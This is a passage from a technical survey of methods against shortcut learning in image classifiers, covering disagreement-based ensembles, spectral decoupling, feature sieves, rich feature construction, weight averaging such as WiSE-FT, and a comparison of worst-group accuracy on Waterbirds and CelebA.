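| ResNet-50, labeled ImageNet | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
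| Vision transformer, labeled ImageNet | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |

The D-BAT scores are for its second model, and the DivDis scores are for the better of two heads. For each method and dataset, the best network beat the second best by 10 to 21 points. The best network on Office-Home was not the best on Waterbirds, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on either dataset.

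On Waterbirds, disagreement raised the score of the ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled images by about 40 points, but the corresponding vision transformer did worse with DivDis than with ERM. On Office-Home, changing the network had a far larger effect than adding D-BAT, and DivDis did worse than ERM in five of the six rows. The best DivDis score on Waterbirds here, 70.5%, is well below the 82.4% reported by Lee and colleagues, who built their own copy of the dataset and randomly altered the training images. Benoit and colleagues used the standard copy without these alterations.

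Adding hypotheses did not close the gap between networks. The researchers increased the number of hypotheses from two to five, using the second-best network for each method and dataset, and the best hypothesis improved by at most about 2 points. D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models on Waterbirds reached only about 45%, compared with 57.1% for its second. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with two. The researchers suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to minimize.

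### Reversing which network works

The best architecture for a task can change even when only the unlabeled images change. Benoit and colleagues showed this by comparing a ResNet-18 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without convolutions. The true task was to distinguish the two sets of CIFAR-10 classes. For each architecture, they found an artificial labeling that it learned more easily than the true one. They then trained D-BAT on about 12,000 images for which the true labeling and both artificial ones agreed. On these images, ERM makes each architecture learn its own artificial labeling, which becomes the first model's shortcut.

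The experiment used two sets of unlabeled images. In the first, the MLP's shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was correct half the time. In the second, these rates were swapped.

| Unlabeled images | MLP accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut at ratio 0, ResNet's at 0.5 | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| MLP's shortcut at ratio 0.5, ResNet's at 0 | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT succeeded when the shortcut its first model had learned was always wrong on the unlabeled images. The relevant spurious ratio therefore depends on the network as well as the data, and calculating it requires knowing which shortcut the first model uses. The reversal was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. On the images that suited the transformer, it scored 76.4% and the ResNet scored 58.1%. On the other images, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet 79.0%.

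The researchers compare this construction to an adversarial attack, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. They tested only D-BAT, because DivDis trains its heads together, which makes it hard to control what the first head learns.

### Attempts at a remedy

Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the spurious ratio of the unlabeled data and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting data with a ratio that suits the chosen loss. To make the results depend less on the network, they suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, or finding a way to choose a good network automatically.

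ACE, a method by Daniels and colleagues, addresses the ratio with a new loss. The user sets a lower bound on how often the cues conflict, and the loss enforces disagreement on only that share of the unlabeled images. Suppose there are 1,000 images, two heads and a bound of 10%. ACE picks the 50 images most likely to get "waterbird" from the first head and "landbird" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and applies no disagreement loss to the other 900. As training continues, it updates the selection and gradually raises the share from zero to the bound.

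In theory, the correct pair of rules minimizes this loss as long as conflicts are at least as common as the bound assumes. In tests on six datasets, a bound of 10% gave the best results of any method when the cues conflicted in 10% of the images, a spurious ratio of 0.9. Its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common, so the bound can also be too low. A bound of 50% gave the best results when conflicts were at least that common and poor results when they were rarer. The user therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the ratio. Daniels and colleagues report that the user can get one from the loss on held-out data, which needs no target labels.

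Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried to remove the need for separate unlabeled data. They trained ensembles of five models on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, changing only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for ImageNet classifiers, an ordinary ensemble reached 39.9% accuracy. Adding D-BAT's loss on unlabeled drawings and other renditions lowered this to 37.8%, and DivDis's loss lowered it to 36.3%. The choice of unlabeled dataset made little difference, but none of the datasets was built to have a particular spurious ratio.

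One method makes randomly chosen pairs of models disagree on the training images that the ensemble finds hardest. Averaging the models' predictions gave 43.0% accuracy with five models and 50.6% with fifty, but this doesn't show that any single model found a better cue. The method also depends on the hard training images being informative. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the hardest images of cows still show grass.

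## Can a single network be trained to learn more features?

Someone who trains several models that disagree, or whose input gradients are orthogonal, must then choose among them. Other methods try to make one network use more of the cues in its training set, without group labels or target images during training. Some limit the network's confidence, some suppress whatever it learns most easily, and others collect features over several rounds of training. Many published results still depend on settings chosen with group labels or test-like data.

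### Limiting the network's confidence

In ordinary training, an example has little effect on the weights once the network classifies it correctly and confidently. For a two-class network with output score ŷ and label y (+1 or −1), the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−yŷ)), and the size of its gradient with respect to the score is 1/(1 + exp(yŷ)). This is 0.27 when yŷ is 1 and 0.007 when it is 5. If the background alone brings most bird images (y = +1) to a score of 5, almost no gradient is left for learning about the bird. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term **gradient starvation** for this effect.

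Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyzed the effect mathematically and proposed a remedy called **spectral decoupling**. It replaces the usual L2 penalty on the weights with an L2 penalty on the output scores, or logits:

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i ŷ_i)) + (λ/2) Σ_i ŷ_i²

A network can lower its loss on an image by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on an old feature also raises the scores of all the other images with that feature, including those the network already classifies well, which increases the penalty when training penalizes scores. A new feature can help the badly classified image without that increase. In very wide, linearized networks with two features, strengthening one feature under a weight penalty provably weakens the trained network's response to the other. Penalizing the scores instead of the weights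 removes this coupling from the equations.

One test of spectral decoupling used a two-class version of Colored MNIST, where the network must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Color predicts it 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training (ERM) and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

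The network trained with the penalty still used color. On test images with the digits removed and only the color left, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the network trained without the penalty. But it was much less confident about these images, so shape could outweigh color when both were present.

The researchers chose the settings on the test data, including when to switch on the penalty (after 450 of 2,000 steps). They note that ordinary overfitting began at about the same step, which might allow tuning without test data. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, found that results depend heavily on the starting point. Spectral decoupling reached 49.8% from random weights and 65.5% after a well-chosen period of ERM. They also used test data for tuning.

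Pezeshki and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. They used a variant that pulls the scores toward a nonzero target. They set the target and penalty strength separately for each hair color and chose all four values by worst-group accuracy. Some of the gain may come from treating the two unbalanced classes differently, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 82.9% with class reweighting alone.

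Spectral decoupling helps little when one cue predicts every training label. With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a score of about 1.6. A single cue that is equally clear in every image can give them all that score, so a second cue can't lower the loss further. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, likewise notes that the method needs data in which no single simple feature is perfectly predictive. This is consistent with the method's failure on the four-block collages.

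Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) constrain the scores differently in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their feature reconstruction regularizer penalizes the network when the feature vector can't be reconstructed from the scores, which discourages the last layer from ignoring most of the features.

### Suppressing what is easy to learn

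Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the assumption that a network computes simple features in its early layers, and that these features then crowd out complex ones in the later layers. Their **feature sieve** attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps:

1. For a fixed number of batches, train the main network as usual, and train the auxiliary network to predict the label from the intermediate layer. The auxiliary network's gradients don't reach the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
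2. Freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it to lower a "forgetting loss", −(1/n) Σ_c log a_c, where a_c is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class c and n is the number of classes.

The forgetting loss is lowest when the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a 99% to 1% split. Minimizing it therefore removes from the early layers whatever made the label easy to predict, so the later layers must use other features. Attaching the auxiliary network to a later layer, or making it deeper, lets the method erase more complex features.

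The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. NICO is a collection of animal photographs taken in different surroundings. For the ImageNet-A test, the researchers trained the networks on nine broad ImageNet classes.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Feature sieve | Data used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in unusual places | 35.3 | 65.8 | Held-out training images |
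| Activities in unusual places | 51.9 | 72.1 | 20% of the test images |
| CelebA, average over groups | 70.3 | 89.0 | Group-labeled validation images |
| NICO, partly new surroundings | 75.9 | 86.2 | Validation images that include the new surroundings |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 40.0 | Ordinary validation images |

The first and last rows are the most informative because their settings did not depend on images from the test conditions. But the 30-point gain in the first row is large in large part because the baseline is weak. ERM after self-supervised pretraining reached 60.9% with the same kind of tuning. Tiwari and Shenoy say they used no knowledge of which attributes were spurious, but they tuned on CelebA using accuracy averaged over the four groups, which requires gender labels to calculate.

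The sieve helped much less on the completely correlated MNIST–CIFAR images. The researchers tuned it on validation images with random digits, where only the photograph predicted the label. Its accuracy on similar test images was 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ERM, a difference of about one standard deviation.

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, use a separate small model to capture the easy features. It might be a linear model, or a shallow convolutional network if the final model is a ResNet. They train it on the task with ERM and then train the final network to minimize

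average loss + λ × I(M; S | Y)

where M is the final network's prediction, S is the small model's prediction and Y is the label. The second term is their conditional mutual information, which is the measure that DivDis penalizes, calculated separately for the examples with each label and then averaged. Without this separation by label, the penalty would punish accuracy, because two accurate models give the same answer most of the time.

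Suppose the small model always follows the background in Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds are on water. If the final network also follows the background, the two models agree on every waterbird, and the mutual information among waterbirds is 0.20. If the final network follows the bird, it gives the same answer for every waterbird, whatever the background, so the mutual information is zero. But it would also be zero for a network that followed the background and memorized the exceptions, so the method presumably needs some other regularization to prevent memorization.

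In practice, the method computes a smoothed version of the penalty from predicted probabilities so that gradient descent can minimize it. The smoothed penalty also responds to differences in confidence. The method led a small network to use both coordinates on Shah and colleagues' slab data, where the simple coordinate predicts every label. Just Train Twice failed on this data because its first model made no errors, so there were no misclassified examples to upweight.

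| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, with penalty | Average, ERM | Average, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 84.3 | 97.3 | 88.6 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 75.3 | 95.6 | 84.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 71.5 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 74.8 | 92.6 | 84.2 |

Vasudeva and colleagues chose the settings for these four datasets with group-labeled validation data. Just Train Twice did better than their penalty on all of them except CivilComments. On Camelyon17, the penalty raised accuracy at the test hospital from 66.5% to 77.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. The penalty also helped when the researchers gave Colored MNIST a second shortcut, a small patch whose position predicted the label. ERM reached 14.0% there, Group DRO 14.1% despite having extra labels, and the penalty 59.4%.

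The small model has to be large enough to learn the simple cue but too small to learn much else. On Waterbirds, a shallow convolutional network worked best. A linear model was too weak to detect the background, while a ResNet also learned something about the birds, so penalizing dependence on the ResNet was less effective. The gain was smaller when the final network was a vision transformer, which scored 70.1% against 67.3% for ERM.

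Yunis looks for simple features in the network's weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of terms σ_j u_j v_jᵀ, where the singular value σ_j gives the term's strength and the singular vectors u_j and v_j give its direction. Removing the weaker half of these terms from every matrix except the last layer's left the performance of several kinds of network almost unchanged.

The resulting method, gradient projection, trains a network and records the top singular vectors of its weights. It then trains again, removing the part of each gradient step along those directions, and repeats this for further rounds. On MNIST–CIFAR, the middle layers of networks from later rounds contained much more information about the photographs than those from early rounds, though this doesn't show that the networks used it in their predictions. On larger image classification networks, ensembles trained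 with gradient projection did no better than ensembles of independently trained networks. A different method in the same thesis, which penalizes networks for having similar representations, did help on these larger networks.

### Collecting features over several rounds

Suppressing a feature risks losing it. **Rich feature construction**, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead finds new features in separate rounds of training and then combines them in one network:

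1. Train a network with ERM, and stop when it begins to overfit.
2. Divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights to minimize the larger of the two groups' average losses. For each further round, divide the examples again by the newest network's errors and add these groups to the earlier ones.
4. Train one feature extractor, with a separate linear layer for each of the earlier networks, to reproduce all of their predictions.

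An engineer then fits a new last layer to this extractor, with or without further training of the extractor itself.

Suppose the first network classifies the two-class Colored MNIST by color. Color gives the right answer for every example in one group and the wrong answer for every example in the other, while shape gives the right answer for 75% of each group. The second network can keep the loss low in both groups only by using shape.

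If the first network makes no errors, one of the groups is empty and the procedure stops. Zhang and colleagues see no need for more rounds in that case, because the features already predict every training label. But a network that recognizes every cow by the grass also makes no errors, so the method can't help when the grass is completely correlated with the label.

On Camelyon17, ERM reached 66.6% accuracy at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. A last layer fitted to the frozen features from two rounds reached 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The researchers chose these settings using only held-out images from the training hospitals. Tuning on labeled images from the validation hospital instead gave nearly the same accuracy, 78.6%.

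The networks from the first and second rounds scored 66.6% and 73.2% on their own, and combining their features raised the score to 78.2%. The number of rounds also matters, since adding features from a third network, which scored only 61.8%, lowered the combined score to 72.9%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ERM does not learn rich enough features on this dataset, contrary to the claim that refitting the last layer is sufficient. They base this on classifiers trained on frozen ERM features, which reached only about 70%. But they fitted those classifiers on data from the training hospitals, so a last layer fitted on more varied data might have done better.

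A network can also have the right features and not use them, as happened on Colored MNIST. With ERM, a classifier on the frozen two-round features reached only 35.6% accuracy, up from 27.3% for ordinary ERM, because color remained the better predictor in training. Five methods that were also given the source of each training example, including invariant risk minimization, reached 68% to 70% on the same features, compared with 44% to 54% from random weights. The researchers used the test data to choose the settings for all these results.

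In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed feature-augmented training, a variant that takes less compute. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, it splits the data at each training step into examples the network currently classifies correctly and examples it misclassifies. The network learns new features through distributionally robust optimization on the misclassified examples and retains the features it already has through empirical risk minimization on the rest.

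In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a formal definition of rich features as those that are both informative and diverse. They identify diversity as the main reason methods that seek rich features do better than ERM on OOD data. Their algorithm, DOREEN, trains several networks with the same architecture simultaneously to promote diversity. They report that it consistently improves OOD performance with a range of training objectives. Rich features can still include shortcuts, since a shortcut is informative about the training labels, so the last layer still has to weight the features correctly.

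### When the simple feature is the right one

Methods that suppress easy features rely on simplicity as a sign that a feature is spurious. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models to predict the shortcut and the core feature separately.

| Small model's test accuracy (%) | Predicting the shortcut | Predicting the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 100.0 | 86.6 |
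| Waterbirds | 78.4 | 60.4 |
| CelebA | 88.3 | 84.3 |

The shortcut is clearly simpler than the intended feature in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but only slightly simpler in CelebA. The researchers say this is why their penalty "is not very effective" on CelebA. Yet the penalty raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 28 points on CelebA and by only 12 on Waterbirds, so the difference in simplicity doesn't predict the gain very well.

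Which features count as simple also depends on the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, the background was about as hard for a pretrained network to learn as the bird had been. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, may recognize them much more easily than a small model does. The test with small models also requires labels for the suspected shortcut, so nobody can run it for a shortcut they don't know about.

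Suppressing the simple feature can lower accuracy when that feature is the right one to use. Zhang and colleagues built an inverse version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the training labels better than color does. ERM on their frozen features reached 71.7% accuracy on it. Predict then Interpolate, which uses a first model's errors to look for the second-easiest feature, reached 70.9% on the ordinary version but 51.0% on the inverse one, about the same as guessing.

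The mutual information penalty also lowers accuracy when a cue wrongly suspected of being spurious keeps predicting the label. On new Colored MNIST images in which color predicted the label 90% of the time, as in one of the two parts of the training data, a network trained with the penalty reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for ERM.

With the feature sieve, the validation data determine which feature the network ends up using. On MNIST–CIFAR, the sieve that Tiwari and Shenoy tuned to keep the photograph scored 48.9% when only the digit was informative, so it had stopped using the digit. When they tuned it on images in which only the digit predicted the label, it reached 99.8% on similar test images. They acknowledge that the simple feature is sometimes the best one and present being able to choose the feature as an advantage. But choosing it this way requires labeled examples in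 which the unwanted cue no longer predicts the label, and an engineer could also use those examples to refit the last layer.

Spectral decoupling and rich feature construction carry less of this risk because they add features and aren't designed to remove the easy ones. But learning more features isn't always better. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that gradient starvation may help networks generalize by keeping them from learning the peculiarities of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly conjecture that it protects against overfitting when the dominant features are the same in the training and test data.

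## Can relying on many spurious cues be safer than relying on one?

The methods so far try to get the core feature into a network's predictions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, argue that a network can also become more robust while it keeps its spurious features, provided it spreads its reliance over many of them. The features seldom all mislead in the same direction at once, so their errors partly cancel. (Lin and Tan had also worked on *ZIN*.)

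Their example has three classes. In training, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

| Score for each class | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
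| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models' predictions gives the correct class, "dog", even though each model is wrong on its own. This happens because the spurious cues favor different wrong classes, while the shape favors "dog" in both models.

With only two classes, averaging the scores of two wrong models can't give the right answer, because both models favor the same wrong class. Averaging can help on a two-class task like Waterbirds, but only on images that at least one model gets right.

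### Averaging a pretrained and a fine-tuned network

Lin and Tan's team wanted to explain why WiSE-FT works so well. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which starts from a network such as CLIP that learned from captioned images on the web. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the task, by checking which of several captions ("a photo of a dog") fits it best. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate on other kinds of images.

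WiSE-FT fine-tunes the network as usual and then averages its weights before and after:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, which was close to the best value in a range of experiments. They tested a large CLIP model on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets: a re-collected version of ImageNet (ImageNet-V2), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches, objects in unusual poses (ObjectNet), and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

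| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. WiSE-FT can average the pretrained and fine-tuned weights because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays in a region where the networks between the two are also accurate. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

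### Images that only the average gets right

Lin and colleagues sorted the test images by whether the pretrained, fine-tuned and averaged versions of a smaller CLIP model classified them correctly. On many images, only the averaged model was right, which they call the "FalseFalseTrue" phenomenon. Averaging weights can also change predictions by chance, so they subtracted the cases in which only the averaged model was wrong, about 0.5% of each test set.

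WiSE-FT beat the better of the two original networks by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 points on ImageNet-A. The remaining FalseFalseTrue images made up a larger share of each set than those gains. This is possible because WiSE-FT lost accuracy on images that exactly one of the original networks got right.

Heatmaps of a few images suggest that the pretrained and fine-tuned networks use different features, and that their average uses more of them. The heatmaps don't show that these features are spurious, because two networks that had each learned a different part of the core feature could produce the same pattern.

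### A vote among cues

The theory treats each feature as a vote for one class. Suppose there are three classes and three independent spurious cues. Each cue is right 80% of the time on new data, and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong classes. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, is then right 91% of the time. If each cue is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right just 42% of the time. Combining spurious cues therefore helps a lot when each is still fairly reliable, but very little when the shift has made them nearly useless.

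Core features always vote for the correct class. In the paper's main example, each of two networks has learned two core features and three spurious ones, and the networks share no features. With probability p, a spurious feature votes for one of the three classes at random; otherwise, it votes for the correct class. At p = 0.9, it votes for the correct class 40% of the time and for each wrong class 30% of the time.

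- A single network is wrong when all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4%. It has to guess when two of them vote for one wrong class and the third for the other, which has a probability of 16.2%. Half of those guesses fail, so the error rate is 13.5%.
- The average has four core votes and six spurious ones. At least four spurious features must now agree on a wrong class even to force a tie, and the error rate is 2.7%.

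The ratio of core to spurious features is the same in both cases, but the average fails only a fifth as often. In general, a single network's error rate is 5p³/27. The paper's main text gives p³/9, which counts only the failed guesses, but its appendix and simulations agree with 5p³/27. Averaging can hurt if one network is much weaker, for example if it has learned no core features and the other has learned five.

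The same model could explain why averaging weights sometimes works better than averaging predictions. A feature that both networks have learned counts twice as much as an unshared one when their predictions are averaged, but four times as much when their weights are averaged, because it is doubled in both the feature extractor and the last layer. This helps if the shared features are mostly core ones. Lin and colleagues conjecture that they are, with some initial support. Averaging weights did better than averaging predictions on the ImageNet variants, but not on four datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the network few relevant core features.

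### When the cues fail together

The calculation depends on the cues failing independently. Lin and colleagues tested this with two versions of MNIST that surround each digit with 32 colored patches. In training, every patch's color predicts the digit. In testing, each color is replaced by a random one with probability p. MultiColorMNIST does this separately for each patch, while in SingleColorMNIST all 32 patches share one color, so they are all right or all wrong. The table shows test accuracy at p = 0.8 when the researchers averaged the predictions of different numbers of small networks, which differed only in their random starting weights.

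| Networks averaged | MultiColorMNIST (%) | SingleColorMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

When the researchers blacked out patches one at a time, each network on MultiColorMNIST turned out to rely on a different subset, so averaging brought in more cues. SingleColorMNIST had only one spurious cue, and averaging did not help. A classifier that used only the color would score 28% there (20% + 80%/10), so the networks apparently ignored the digit's shape.

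Even a network with many separate cues fails if all the spurious ones point to the same wrong answer. In the example with four core votes and six spurious ones, the spurious features would outvote the core ones six to four, just as they do three to two in a single network. Lin and colleagues measure expected accuracy over random shifts and contrast this with earlier theory, which considers the worst possible shift.

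### Overconfident fine-tuned networks

Averaging two models' predictions also works badly if one model is overconfident. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned CLIP model was right 37% of the time but gave its chosen class an average probability of over 70%. The pretrained model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy, so the fine-tuned model can dominate the average even when it is wrong.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, BANG (balanced averaging), changes only the fine-tuning step, where it uses two standard techniques that reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. BANG then averages the weights as WiSE-FT does.

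| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned with both techniques | 82.9 | 43.6 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| BANG with both techniques | 81.6 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

The two techniques also improve the fine-tuned model itself, so better-balanced confidence may not explain the whole gain of 1.9 points. To separate the effects, the researchers reduced the ordinary fine-tuned model's share of the average, which raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%. This amounts to WiSE-FT with a smaller α, and they chose the best α for each test set, so the 1.1-point gain is probably somewhat overstated. BANG also corrected more of the fine-tuned model's mistakes. With BANG, the fine-tuned model was wrong but the pretrained model and the average were both right on 13.4%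 of the shifted test images, compared with 10.6% with WiSE-FT.

### Averaging many fine-tuned networks

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) averages the weights of networks from many separate fine-tuning runs. All the runs start from the same pretrained weights but use different learning rates, data orders, image alterations and other settings. These settings can differ only moderately, because networks whose weights end up too far apart can't be usefully averaged.

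For squared error, the expected error of an average of M networks is approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate from the average in the same way. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.9, averaging 20 networks lowers the combined contribution of variance and covariance to the error from 1 to 0.905. If the covariance is 0.5, it lowers it to 0.525. The method therefore encourages differences between runs.

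The researchers tested the method on DomainBed, five datasets, including PACS and Office-Home, in which the test images come from a style or location left out of training. Average accuracy was 65.6% for a single network, 67.6% for an average of 20 and 68.0% for an average of 60. The best earlier method, SWAD, which averages weights from different points in one training run, reached 66.9%. The averaged networks also had better features for last-layer retraining. When the researchers refit the last layer on 20% of the Office-Home art images, accuracy on that style was 70.4%, versus 68.0% for an ordinary ERM network.

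### One strong shortcut

When different runs rely on different spurious cues, averaging reduces the resulting errors because they count as variance. It can't correct an error that every run makes, such as relying on color, because that error is bias. Ramé and colleagues demonstrated this on the two-class Colored MNIST, whose color cue reverses in testing. A single network scored 10.3%, and an average of 20 scored 10.6%. This explanation agrees with Lin and colleagues' results on SingleColorMNIST.

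WiSE-FT has the same weakness on Waterbirds. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that it reached 97.6% average accuracy but only 65.9% worst-group accuracy with a large CLIP model, and 91.0% and 49.8% with a smaller one. Worst-group accuracy was much higher on CelebA (80.0% with the large model) and MetaShift (93.9%), so the method doesn't fail on every dataset with a known shortcut.

These averaging methods need no group labels or images from the target conditions, but they need a suitable pretrained network. WiSE-FT needs one that can already attempt the task, even if poorly. In tests by Wortsman and colleagues, WiSE-FT improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs, although the pretrained model had scored below 30% on both.

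Two newer papers relate indirectly to the many-cues explanation. *StarFT* (2025) says it remains unclear which parts of a pretrained model's knowledge make it robust. It takes the opposite approach to Lin and colleagues, using text descriptions to discourage spurious decision rules during fine-tuning. It reports more consistent robustness across benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tracks individual features inside CLIP. In one example, the pretrained model mistakes a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning with a constraint that preserves the model's general features, the schooner feature is still active, but the pirate-ship feature is stronger. This fits the idea that keeping many features helps, but it doesn't test whether spurious ones contribute.

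Plain averaging also leaves the diversity of the models to chance. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) instead replaces a trained network's last layer with several classifiers and adds a loss term that makes them differ. This improved worst-group accuracy without group annotations. Yunis tried weighting the members of a language-model ensemble separately for each piece of text, based on each member's uncertainty or its prediction's distance from the ensemble's. Neither rule did better than equal weights on OOD text, which Yunis attributes to the difficulty of telling whether a prediction that differs from the ensemble's is correct.

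## How do the methods compare on equal terms?

Most papers compare a new method with published scores for older ones, even when the methods used different amounts of information. The table therefore shows which group labels each method used to fit the model and which it used to tune it. The first seven rows follow Kirichenko and colleagues. The others come from *SAGE*, whose method uses no group labels.

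| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, mean (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | None | Validation set | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | None | Validation set | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Group subsampling | Training set | Validation set | 89.1 | – | 85.6 | – |
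| SSA | Validation set | Validation set | 89.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Validation set | Validation set | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Learning from Failure | None | Validation set | 78.0 | 91.2 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| DaC | None | Validation set | 92.3 | 95.3 | 81.9 | 91.4 |
| MaskTune | None | None | 86.4 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 91.3 |
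| DISC | None | None | 88.7 | 93.8 | – | – |
| SAGE | None | None | 89.5 | 93.5 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| ERM, rerun for SAGE | None | None | 73.2 | 90.8 | 44.6 | 95.5 |

SSA uses the labeled validation set to estimate group labels for the training set. DaC splits images into parts and recombines them. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained network relies on most, then trains the network further. DISC looks for concepts whose link to the label is unstable and edits the training data to weaken their influence.

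SAGE clusters the training images by their CLIP features and fine-tunes an image generator to produce more images like those in the small clusters. It then refits the last layer on generated images, with equal numbers from each cluster. Its worst-group accuracy is within about 4 points of the best method on each dataset. But it gets outside information from CLIP and the image generator, which were both trained on large collections of other images.

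These scores still come from different training setups. Alavi reran four of the methods with the same pretrained ResNet-50 and optimizer, using three seeds and always keeping the network from the last epoch.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 44.8 | 20.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6 | 49.8 | 71.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 87.6 | 80.5 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.9 |

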